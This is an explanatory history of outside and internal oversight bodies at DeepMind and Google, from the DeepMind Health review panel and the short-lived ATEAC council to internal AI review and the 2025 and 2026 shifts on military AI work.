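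Dominic King, who led DeepMind Health, replied on the day of publication. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, said that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. On the tie to Alphabet, he promised to be clearer about the legally binding agreements with hospitals, which kept control of their data. This did not answer the panel's question, which was about commitments that were not legally binding. King did not propose a way to protect DeepMind's promises from its owner.

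### New terms for the reviewers

In the last chapter of its 2018 report, the panel described new rules for its own governance. These included paying each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS, and requiring them to attend at least three of the four meetings each year. Paying nine reviewers would cost about £55,400 a year, more than the panel's whole original budget, but it would let people without a generous employer afford to serve.

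Other rules gave DeepMind more influence. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman, who had chosen the original nine, held that post. In 2017 the panel had proposed staggered three-year terms to give members time to learn the subject, and DeepMind had said it agreed. The new rules instead provided for one-year appointments, with a suggested limit of three years. Reviewers who wanted to stay would have to be reappointed through the company's process each year, and would now lose a fee if they were not.

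DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers planned to publish outside the annual report, to give it time to respond. This was not a veto, and giving a company time to correct errors is reasonable. But in 2017 the panel had said its members could speak to the press "however and whenever" they wished. The notice period could also let DeepMind announce a remedy before the public heard about the problem.

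The reviewers accepted all of these terms. Each is fairly common on advisory bodies, and the company seems to have offered them in good faith, but together they made the panel somewhat less independent while it was asking its most difficult questions. Three new members, including the barrister David Lock, replaced Bracken, Horton and Martin Bromiley. They had only a few months before the panel no longer had a DeepMind Health to review.

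### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They presented the move as a milestone and said that one reason for selling DeepMind in 2014 had been the chance to use Google's scale. They wrote that the team would stay in London under King and that hospitals would keep control of patient data.

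The Verge (2018) reported that DeepMind would keep its medical research, including its work on eye disease and breast cancer, and that only the team working on commercial products would leave. But the transfer affected the part of DeepMind Health that had caused the public concern, because Streams was the product that handled the records of patients in daily care.

In 2016 Suleyman said that "at no stage" would patient data be linked to Google accounts, products or services, according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018). Google could still honour this in a narrow sense by keeping hospital records separate from people's search histories and email, but the promise was harder to keep in its plain sense because Streams was about to become a Google product. Sam Smith of medConfidential told The Verge that DeepMind had insisted it would not give data to Google, but that this hadn't covered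 Alphabet giving Google the whole of DeepMind Health.

DeepMind initially said that little would change. The Royal Free told Digital Health that its data-sharing arrangements remained the same. King said that DeepMind would keep the contracts and the patient data "at this stage", according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*. The contracts did later move. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs several London hospitals, transferred its agreement to Google Health UK, according to its announcement *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*.

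The hospitals could refuse to transfer their contracts, but the panel had no comparable right, and its work stopped. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British organisation, and that this structure was unlikely to suit a unit with global ambitions. TechCrunch could not establish whether Google would appoint its own reviewers for Streams. Huppert later wrote that neither Google Health nor DeepMind's research group had adopted an equivalent.

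The official reason is a much better explanation for changing the panel than for closing it without a replacement. Its nine members, chosen largely for their knowledge of British public life, would have struggled to oversee products in American or Indian hospitals, but Google could have added members or set up other panels alongside this one. Streams was running in British hospitals under British law, so Google could have kept the existing reviewers for that work at very little cost. The panel had also said that its principles were meant to apply worldwide.

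Nobody has shown that Google moved Streams to get rid of the reviewers. Google had obvious commercial reasons for the move, since it was building a health division under a new head, David Feinberg, and a hospital app plainly belonged there. The reviewers could not have obstructed the decision, which was the weakness they had identified in June.

### Disputes over information, influence and independence

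The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that panel members had questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could remain independent of Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Google had discussed restructuring the panel in 2018 but dropped the idea.

In 2017 the reviewers described their access as "almost unfettered", and Huppert writes that they could have any information they wanted apart from patient data. But he also writes that, because they had signed no confidentiality agreement, DeepMind could not tell them about matters at Alphabet or about some dealings with other organisations that required secrecy. They therefore had almost no access to decisions about the future of the company they were reviewing.

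A member of an independent review panel who signs a secrecy agreement may learn about a planned takeover but cannot warn anyone, while a member who doesn't sign is free to speak but may hear of the takeover only when the public does. As a compromise, members could agree to keep a commercial plan secret until the company announces it, and then publish what they had advised. Under that arrangement, the DeepMind Health reviewers would have lost some freedom, but Google would have had to hear their objections before it took over Streams.

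The dispute about influence matches Bracken's complaint that members needed the powers of company directors. According to the public record, DeepMind often took the panel's advice, but mostly on matters that required little sacrifice, such as publishing contracts, meeting medical colleges and improving the app. It was much slower to act on the advice about money and ownership, which would have limited what DeepMind or Alphabet could do later. The reviewers stated their concern about DeepMind's independence publicly in their 2018 report.

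The documents broadly support the Journal's account, but they do not show how bitter the disagreements were. Engadget's summary does not name the members who complained. Huppert, who stepped down as chair under a term limit the panel had set for itself, remembers the panel as "an excellent experiment." He thinks it improved DeepMind Health but did not last long enough, or become well enough known, to earn public trust.

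### Were the reviewers serving themselves?

Sergey Brin complained that outside overseers serve themselves. Mallaby defends the panel's closure and quotes from the chapter on the business model in the panel's 2018 report.

Some passages do seem written for a wider audience. The chapter begins by saying that public opinion had turned against the technology giants, which people saw as monopolies that paid too little tax. It mentions the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, although DeepMind was not involved. In the section on principles, the reviewers "make no apology" for wanting other companies to raise their standards. The panel's subject was hospital software, so a Google executive could reasonably have questioned its advice on tax and the living wage.

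But the rest of the chapter is much more favourable to DeepMind. The reviewers say they found no plan to sell patients' data or use it for advertising. They praise the company for letting hospitals switch to other suppliers, and for leaving Moorfields Eye Hospital in control of the research data that DeepMind had helped to clean up. They write that people may suspect a hidden agenda, but that they do not believe there is one. They warn, as a paid consultant might, that DeepMind's silence would feed the suspicion.

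The reviewers' conduct does not suggest self-interest either. They worked unpaid at first, and when they asked for payment they did so openly and chose a modest rate. In July 2017, while the press was condemning DeepMind over the Royal Free records, they published a summary of legal advice that largely cleared the company, although joining in the condemnation would have been an easy way to get publicity. medConfidential attacked them for being too lenient. If they had a bias that year, it was probably in DeepMind's favour, perhaps because Suleyman had chosen them and treated them well.

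The strongest support for Brin's complaint is the breadth of the twelve principles, which reflected the members' views on how companies in general should behave. Google could have addressed this by agreeing a narrower remit. The question about Alphabet would have remained, because it concerned the patients whose records DeepMind held. That question was answered within five months.

### The end of Streams and the patients' lawsuit

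Google had promised to expand Streams. Imperial began using the app in January 2019, mainly to let clinicians see test results at the bedside. In July 2019 DeepMind (2019) reported early findings from the Royal Free. Streams still contained no AI, but DeepMind said the team now wanted to add AI that could predict kidney injury before the NHS algorithm detected it.

Two years later Google shut Streams down. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported that Google moved more than 130 health employees to its search and Fitbit divisions in June 2021, and that Feinberg then left to run Cerner, a medical records company. Google Health told Imperial that it planned to withdraw the app, and the trust stopped using it at the end of July. By then only the Royal Free still had a contract, according to Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination*, and its five-year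 partnership was also nearly over.

Google had closed the British panel on the grounds that Streams was going global, but the hospitals that Telecare Aware names as users were all in England, and the app seems never to have gone global. The closure also gave some force to the panel's 2018 concern that hospitals might become too dependent on DeepMind's software to leave, although the problem they faced turned out to be that its owner could lose interest in it while their staff still relied on it.

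In 2021 Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, began a claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the approximately 1.6 million people whose records had started the controversy. He initially relied on data protection law, but after the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar mass action over Google's tracking of iPhone users, he dropped that claim and sued for misuse of private information.

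Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of a group without each member having to join. The law allows this only if everyone in the group has the same interest in the claim. To avoid examining 1.6 million medical histories, his lawyers had to argue from the minimum that every member could prove. But some patients might have had records showing little more than a single hospital visit, and others might have spoken publicly about their illnesses. A court could not assume that every member of the group had suffered an intrusion serious enough to win compensation.

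The High Court threw out the case, Prismall v Google, in May 2023 on these grounds, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal in December 2024. Neither court held a trial on whether Google and DeepMind had misused the records. The size of the transfer had made it controversial, but it also made it harder for the patients to sue together, because it was harder to show what such a large group had in common. An individual with a sensitive record might have had a stronger claim, but would have risked legal costs far greater than any likely award.

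## Google's external advisory council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, four months after announcing the transfer of Streams that ended DeepMind's health panel, Google announced an outside body of its own, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google wanted the council's advice on AI across the whole company, a much wider subject than hospital software. It cancelled the council on 4 April, before the members had met.

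### The protest over Project Maven

The council's troubles began with an earlier argument about military work. In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analyse drone footage. Most employees learned of it only in 2018, when a colleague wrote about it on an internal forum, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). Executives said the work was defensive, but some employees feared it would eventually make drone strikes more lethal, and that Google would take on more military contracts.

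Google held three town halls on the ethics of AI, but the protest kept growing. Its organisers made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly company-wide meeting, and kept count of the people who resigned over it. Nearly 5,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract. One employee, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How Silicon Valley’s Angry Right-Wing Sends Its Message To Washington, DC*, said the signatories came from across the political spectrum.

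In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to build AI weapons. Pichai later played down the effect of the protest, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum."

In August that year employees learned from the press that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, and in November 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In the annual staff survey, the share who had confidence in Pichai and his management team fell by 18 points to 74%. Many employees had also learned from the protests how to organise a public letter, and had reason to think one could work.

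### What Google wanted from the council

Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council at an AI conference in San Francisco. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider some of the hardest questions arising under the AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning, meaning whether systems that learn from examples treat some groups worse than others. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), he said on stage that the council would have no set agenda and could not veto projects, but that its reports "will help keep us honest".

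Walker told the audience that Google already vetted its AI work carefully. It had decided not to sell face recognition technology because customers might misuse it, and it had released a lip-reading algorithm because it thought the benefits outweighed the worries about surveillance. If the council had existed then and opposed releasing the lip-reading algorithm, Google could still have released it.

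The public might have heard about such a disagreement, depending on who wrote the reports. MIT Technology Review understood that the council would write them and help determine whether projects broke the AI Principles. In his post, Walker said only that "we plan to publish a report summarizing the discussions", which suggests that Google would write it. A company summarising criticism of itself can easily leave out how strongly people felt. Walker also encouraged members to share general lessons from the discussions in their other work, but did not say whether they could publish a dissent.

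Google chose the members, who would serve for 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. They were unpaid, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Google's announcement gave them no right to inspect documents or interview staff.

The council's first task was to "stress test" Google's proposed policy on face recognition, according to *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* by Bryson (2019), one of the members. Google planned to give the subject a whole day, which she reckoned was at least a quarter of the time it expected from them. Critical outsiders can find serious mistakes in a draft policy in one day. But four days a year would not have been enough for them to learn what else Google was doing, so they would have depended on the company to bring them the right problems.

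### The eight members

Google (2019) published biographies of the members, who came from several countries and very different professions.

| Member | Position in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Economics of privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied mathematics and data science |
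| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | AI, psychology and AI ethics |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy |
| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Machine translation and music technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Drones and industrial engineering |
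| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy |

Unlike the attendees of the 2015 SpaceX meeting, some of these members studied the ethics of technology for a living, and none ran an AI lab. Most appointments caused little argument.

Gibbens and James were the exceptions. Gibbens had trained at the US Air Force Academy and managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk, a military drone, before founding a company that worked on automation in energy and defence. James had served under both Presidents Bush and was running the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Her biography did not mention any work on AI, but neither did that of Burns, a former deputy secretary of state, and nobody seems to have protested against his appointment. James's opponents at Google were mostly concerned about her politics.

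### From announcement to cancellation

Objections began on the first day. MIT Technology Review reported on 26 March that AI experts had questioned the choice of Gibbens because of Maven, and the choice of James because she had campaigned against LGBTQ rights and her organisation had spread misinformation about climate change.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). He tweeted that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". He did not mention James, and Gizmodo said it was unclear whether the backlash against her had influenced him. Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) reported that "other members"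 had quit in protest, but only Acquisti had left.

On Monday 1 April, a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove James. The group did not ask Google to remove Gibbens or close the council. Gizmodo reprinted an early copy signed by 16 employees and 38 outside supporters, including the writer Naomi Klein and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. By 5:30 p.m. New York time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed.

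The number of employees who had signed the letter passed 1,000 on 2 April, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Two days later the organisers claimed more than 2,300, as well as over 300 supporters from universities, industry and campaign groups. Segal (2019), in a news review for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a total of 2,476 employees on 5 April, about half as many as had signed the Maven letter and around 2.5% of the workforce of Google and Alphabet. However, the 2019 letter had gathered most of those signatures in four days.

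On the afternoon of 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council. "It's become clear that in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted," the company said. It added that it was "going back to the drawing board" and would look for "different ways of getting outside opinions on these topics". Google did not mention James or the letter, or say whether inviting her had been a mistake. "Current environment" could have meant its own staff, the press or American politics in general.

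### The case against James and her reply

The employees who wrote the letter thought that appointing someone to the council was itself an endorsement. They argued that Google could not choose an ethics adviser who was "committed to trans erasure" while telling its trans employees that it supported them. Their complaint rested partly on her comments about the Equality Act, a proposed federal ban on discrimination against LGBTQ people. She had said the act would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males", according to Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role*.

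The signatories also pointed out that some AI systems failed to recognise trans people, women of colour or more feminine voices, and that governments could use AI to watch and profile immigrants. They argued that the people most at risk should therefore have been at the centre of the council, and that Google had instead appointed someone who opposed those people's interests. An employee who helped to draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails for the same people whom Heritage's policies would harm. The argument was directly relevant to the council's work, since face recognition was its first subject, though the signatories may not have known that.

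James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, replied that she had joined to offer a conservative perspective and to test her thinking on people who might disagree with her. She objected strongly to the names employees had called her. She was a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation, and the hostility at Google reminded her of helping to integrate a white school in Richmond, Virginia, at twelve, when other pupils stuck pins in her and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that she accepted every member of the human family unconditionally, and that the other council members had lost the chance to ask her how this fitted with her policy views.

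Her history shows that she knew something about discrimination, but it does not address the staff's complaint, which was about the policies she supported in 2019. She did not mention the Equality Act and wrote almost nothing about what AI might do to trans people or immigrants. Still, her offer to answer questions deserved to be taken seriously, because in a closed meeting with Bryson and Floridi she would have had to defend her views to people who knew a great deal about the technology.

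James saw a seat on the council as an invitation to debate. Her opponents saw it as an honour, and thought that even an excellent discussion could not undo the damage Google had done by inviting her. Google had encouraged both views. In his announcement, Walker stressed that members spoke only for themselves, but also wrote that the company was "honored" to name them.

### Google's search for a conservative

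Google clearly wanted some political breadth. The employees complained in their letter that the person who took credit for choosing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". The idea is reasonable in itself, because rules for AI need support from people with different politics, and a council of liberal academics would have had little influence with conservatives in Washington. *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals*, by James's colleagues at the Heritage Foundation, similarly argued that she would have brought balance.

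Google also had business reasons to please conservatives, who were accusing it of suppressing their views in search results. Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness". MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have created the council, and put James and Gibbens on it, to appease its critics on the right.

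No one has produced direct evidence of that motive, but James's article gives it some support. She had found the invitation reassuring because of the reports about search results. After the cancellation, she asked how Google could expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She evidently thought the seat was connected to Google's wider relations with conservatives.

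Wanting a range of views doesn't explain why Google chose her in particular. The company could presumably have found a conservative who had worked on privacy or technology regulation, and whose value to the council would have been easier to explain. Walker had already spoken at Heritage about cross-border surveillance, according to Gizmodo. The people responsible may have thought of the best-known conservative institution they had dealt with.

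### The members who stayed

Floridi had not known who the other members would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). He wrote on Facebook that asking James for advice was a "grave error", and he recommended that Google remove her. But he did not resign. He thought the council was a good idea and said he would redouble his efforts to support "the voice of reason", though he might have to leave later if he failed to make a difference.

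Bryson also stayed. She said "bullying and shunning" were not solutions, and that she would have tried to persuade James if they had sat in the same meetings. Defending her position on Twitter, she wrote, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." She did not name the person, which put the rest of the council under suspicion.

These members had to defend Google's decision without knowing the reasons for it. Vox reported that people were swamping them with demands to justify staying. Bryson had expected Google either to stand by James or to change its mind about her. Others told her that the company would give up, but she didn't believe them. After it did, she tweeted, "I was wrong, and the people who called me naive were right."

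She continued to defend the council after it closed. She thought Google had assembled exactly the group it wanted, and that the members would have tested its face recognition policy well. She believed that everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf critics had attacked the council. That is hard to judge, because Google never showed the draft policy to the members' critics and was free to ignore the council's recommendations. But her account does show that the closure prevented a full day of outside review of the policy.

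### If Google had left James off the list

The simplest explanation for the council's collapse is that Google chose one unacceptable member, James. Without her, the council would probably have met in April. Android Authority also mentions calls to remove Gibbens, but these never grew into a campaign like the one against James.

Google could have removed James, which was all the letter's signers had asked for, and kept the other six members. But that would have meant telling conservatives that the head of one of their main institutions was unfit to advise it, shortly after Pichai had discussed fairness with the president. If Google had kept her, the petition would have continued to grow and more members might have left. Closing the council let Google avoid deciding publicly whether she was acceptable. James still accused it of giving in to "a rage mob".

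Leaving her off would not have solved every problem. Vox listed military applications among the subjects the council would consider, and Gibbens ran a company that worked in defence. If the members had recommended that Google accept another contract like Maven, employees would have asked whether Gibbens had influenced the advice. Google had published no conflict-of-interest rules.

### A selection without explanation

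Several specialists interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* blamed the way Google had chosen the members. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said companies should disclose their selection criteria. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its choices and what it hoped the council would achieve. The investor and campaigner Ellen Pao called it a "huge mistake" not to tell members who their colleagues would be.

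Google staff told Bryson that they had looked for people who knew things Google didn't, represented a broad range of backgrounds, would say exactly what they thought, and were respectful enough to listen and willing to change their minds. These criteria were sensible, and Google could have published them with the list of members. It would then have had to explain what James knew that Google did not. An honest answer might have been that she understood American conservatives, but that would have meant admitting that the council had a political purpose as well as a technical one.

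Consulting employees would have been harder, because a list of possible members could easily have reached the press before anyone had accepted. The previous August, somebody had leaked remarks from a company meeting to a reporter in real time. But Google employed many people who worked on fairness in AI, and talking privately with a few of them would probably have revealed the objection to James.

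Google could also have shown each candidate the full list before asking for a decision. Floridi's comments suggest that he would have objected to James, and Acquisti might have declined privately. The managers would have learned that two of their experts were unhappy while they could still change the list quietly. Google's failure to do this probably best explains how an avoidable mistake became a public crisis.

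A better procedure might not have protected James, though. The staff who opposed her did not object mainly to how Google had chosen her, and published criteria would probably not have changed their minds. Consultation would have helped mostly by leading Google to choose someone else.

### A council with little to offer

Other critics thought the council was not worth saving. Vox called membership "an unpaid, toothless position" and argued that nobody could understand everything Google was doing, let alone give detailed guidance on it, in four meetings. Raicu thought four meetings a year were too few to keep up with AI development. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with authority to refuse projects. Evan Selinger, who had questioned DeepMind's ethics board in 2014, called for "clear and robust institutional powers" and for the board itself to be accountable. Meredith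 Whittaker, a Google employee who had helped organise the walkout, praised the protesters for rejecting "ethics-washing" (Common Dreams, 2019).

The council's lack of power affected how people behaved once the dispute over James began. Employees had no reason to tolerate her for the sake of a body that could not stop another contract like Project Maven. Google had dropped Maven after a staff protest, so a protest letter must have looked more effective than anything the council could do. Members who left lost only a chance to be heard, and Google could close the council with a short statement because it had given nobody a right to object.

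ATEAC's lack of power was not enough to cause its failure, because Google had run a purely advisory council before. Floridi and seven other independent members had advised the company on the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove some results about them. They held public meetings in seven cities and published recommendations in February 2015. That council had a single question to answer, and people could follow its work and judge its members by more than their reputations. ATEAC had no set agenda and had not yet done any work, so critics could judge it only by who its members were.

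More power could also have made the protest worse, because employees would have had much more reason to fear James's vote if the council had been able to block products. So the council's lack of power explains why Google abandoned it so easily, but not why employees objected.

Bryson answered the complaint about power by pointing out that the council was meant to bring in people who thought differently from Google's own staff, and that it was neither an ethics board nor intended to control the company. A private group of advisers can usefully offer different views. But Walker had publicly announced the council as a way to keep Google honest, which promised much more than occasional advice.

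### The other ways of getting outside opinion

Google put a statement ending the council at the top of Walker's announcement. The statement was still there in August 2026 and did not mention a replacement. Google does not appear to have announced another outside council to advise on its AI work as a whole.

Google's promise to find different ways of getting outside opinions was vague enough that nobody could easily show the company had broken it. Walker's original post had already said that Google would keep gathering feedback from partners and organisations around the world, in addition to the council. Google could continue those conversations, choose whom to talk to each time, and say that this fulfilled the promise.

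Vox had suggested a more demanding board that would meet more often and publish specific recommendations. It would not have needed blocking power, but Google would have had to report whether it had followed the recommendations and why. Four days after the cancellation, The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) drew attention to Google's internal review body, which was still in place.

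## Internal review and personal influence in place of outside bodies

Google's own staff were already reviewing its AI work when it closed ATEAC in April 2019. They could stop a project, which the council could not have done. DeepMind also set up its own committees. After Google ended the independence talks in 2021, these internal reviewers and Hassabis's personal influence were the main checks left on how Google used DeepMind's technology.

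### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

The AI Principles of June 2018 had two parts. The first set out seven objectives, such as benefiting society, avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The second listed four kinds of work that Google would not do:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
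- anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said it would still work with armed forces on other things, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

Reviewers could weigh an objective against a product's other merits, so two reasonable people might reach opposite conclusions about the same product. A ban left much less room for judgment. If a customer asked for software to guide missiles, the reviewers had to refuse, however useful or profitable it might be.

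Walker described the review process in December 2018. A responsible innovation team assessed each project first, and senior specialists from across Alphabet advised on the technology. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives. Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then.

Some of these reviews cost the company business. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud unit had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared the system would repeat old biases about race and gender. An outside council that met four times a year would probably never have heard about the deal.

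DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Before DeepMind released the protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold program, it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biosecurity and human rights, but they had no vote on the release. By 2025, a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, conducted the reviews. Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council, which recommended precautions against extreme risks.

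| Question | Google's review under the AI Principles | DeepMind's committees |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Google's management | DeepMind's management |
| Who pays them? | Google, their employer | DeepMind, with Google's money |
| What may they see? | Confidential products and contracts | Research, papers and collaborations before release |
| May they publish without consent? | No | No |
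| Can they block a decision? | Yes, unless Pichai overrules them | Yes for DeepMind's own work, but apparently not for Google's contracts |
| Who can dissolve the body? | Google's management | DeepMind's or Google's management |

Both arrangements had more access and more power to block projects than the health panel or ATEAC, but their weakness was that nobody in them was independent of the company. In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google had split up the responsible innovation team and moved most of its members to another department, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

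### Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which published research on the harms of AI. The team did not vet products, but the way its leaders left shows how Google treated criticism from employees whose job was to provide it.

In late 2020, Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper warning about the energy that large language models use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and had been submitted too late for proper review.

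Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company.

Google may have had a fair complaint about the files, and many companies check their researchers' papers before publication. But Google's managers judged the paper, then Gebru's objection to their judgement, and then the conduct of the colleague who looked into it. Nobody outside the company could review these decisions. Members of DeepMind's health panel, by contrast, could publish whatever criticism they liked, and DeepMind could not fire them because it did not employ them.

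### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis no longer thinks an outside board was the answer. He told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would work even if DeepMind and Google did not trust each other. He later decided to focus on building trust, so that he could take part in decisions when safety issues came up. A former DeepMind researcher who disagrees with him quoted these remarks in an essay for Transformer, an AI newsletter.

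Hassabis told Mallaby why he gave up on guarantees. He thinks that a board would fail in a crisis, that people who write fixed principles set limits in the wrong place, and that bargaining for guarantees destroys trust.

The first reason is the best supported. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted for theirs, but it could not use it against the people who did the work. DeepMind's staff were similarly loyal to Hassabis, so a board that tried to overrule him might have met the same resistance. This is a reason to doubt that a board could have restrained DeepMind's founders, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could have restrained Google, because on a question like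 military work the staff would probably have sided with the board.

The second reason is also plausible. The ban in the 2014 sale, as Metz and colleagues describe it, would have stopped a defence ministry from using DeepMind's technology to protect its hospitals from hackers, a use few of DeepMind's staff would have minded. But a badly drawn ban is a reason to give someone the power to change it, ideally someone who wouldn't profit from the change. An ethics board could have filled that role.

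Years of talks evidently strained relations between DeepMind and Google. But companies that trust each other routinely sign contracts, partly because they know that managers change. Google had accepted conditions in 2014, and the sale still went through. The talks may have damaged trust mainly because DeepMind was asking for control of something Google already owned.

Suleyman has reached a similar conclusion about the structures he once fought for. His agreement with Hassabis deserves some weight, because the two founders are estranged and Suleyman has no obvious wish to defend him. But Hassabis reached this view as a senior executive at Google and Suleyman as one at Microsoft, and neither has much to gain now from saying that such companies need outside overseers.

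The argument is hard to test fairly because personal influence leaves little public evidence. If Hassabis privately persuaded Pichai to drop a dangerous product, nobody outside Google would know. The argument can be tested only on issues where Hassabis had already made his position public, and the clearest of these is military work.

### The end of the weapons promise

In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The conditions of the 2014 sale and the AI Principles also included statements against such work.

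On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles with a shorter version that dropped the list of forbidden work, including the promises on weapons and surveillance. In the new version, Google calls for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and says it will go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Hassabis announced the change in a post he wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

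Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis has said "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true of someone who had helped write the post that removed the weapons ban. The two positions are not quite contradictory, because Hassabis could mean that he and Google still care about human rights and human control. But anyone could check whether Google was keeping a promise not to make weapons, whereas only Google can say whether it thinks the benefits of a particular contract outweigh the risks.

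In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court.

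The Information reported the contract's terms, relying on one anonymous source. According to tokenfeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached*, the contract states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but these restrictions are not legally enforceable, and Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". traeai quotes a Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, telling The New York Times that the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses "without appropriate human oversight".

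Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate". Suppose Gemini sorts drone footage and proposes 200 targets in an hour, and one officer approves each in a few seconds. The Pentagon could call that human oversight, and if the reported terms are accurate, Google could disagree but could not stop it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has warned that AI could give operators less time to assess each target, and that rapid recommendations make errors harder to check for (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*).

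Google's internal review has a similar limit. The company says it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles. Reviewers can do this before Google signs, but the company has a limited view of what users do on a classified network because it is cut off from the internet. Before 2025, reviewers could also have cited a written ban. Now they have to show that a contract fails a general test of benefits and risks, and persuade executives who want to sign it.

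Turner tried to use the influence that Hassabis recommends. While Google and the Pentagon were negotiating, he wrote a counteroffer with oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says they didn't address it before Google signed. He also says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and that Google's restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's.

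This is only Turner's side of the story, and he resigned over the deal. Hassabis may have argued against it in private, in which case his influence was not enough to change the result. Or he may have thought the deal was right, in which case his judgement had moved far from the conditions he set in 2014, and no independent person was there to hold him to them. Turner concedes that he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, so insiders' influence may have had some value. But this was the one issue on which DeepMind's founders had stated a clear position, and personal influence did not preserve it.

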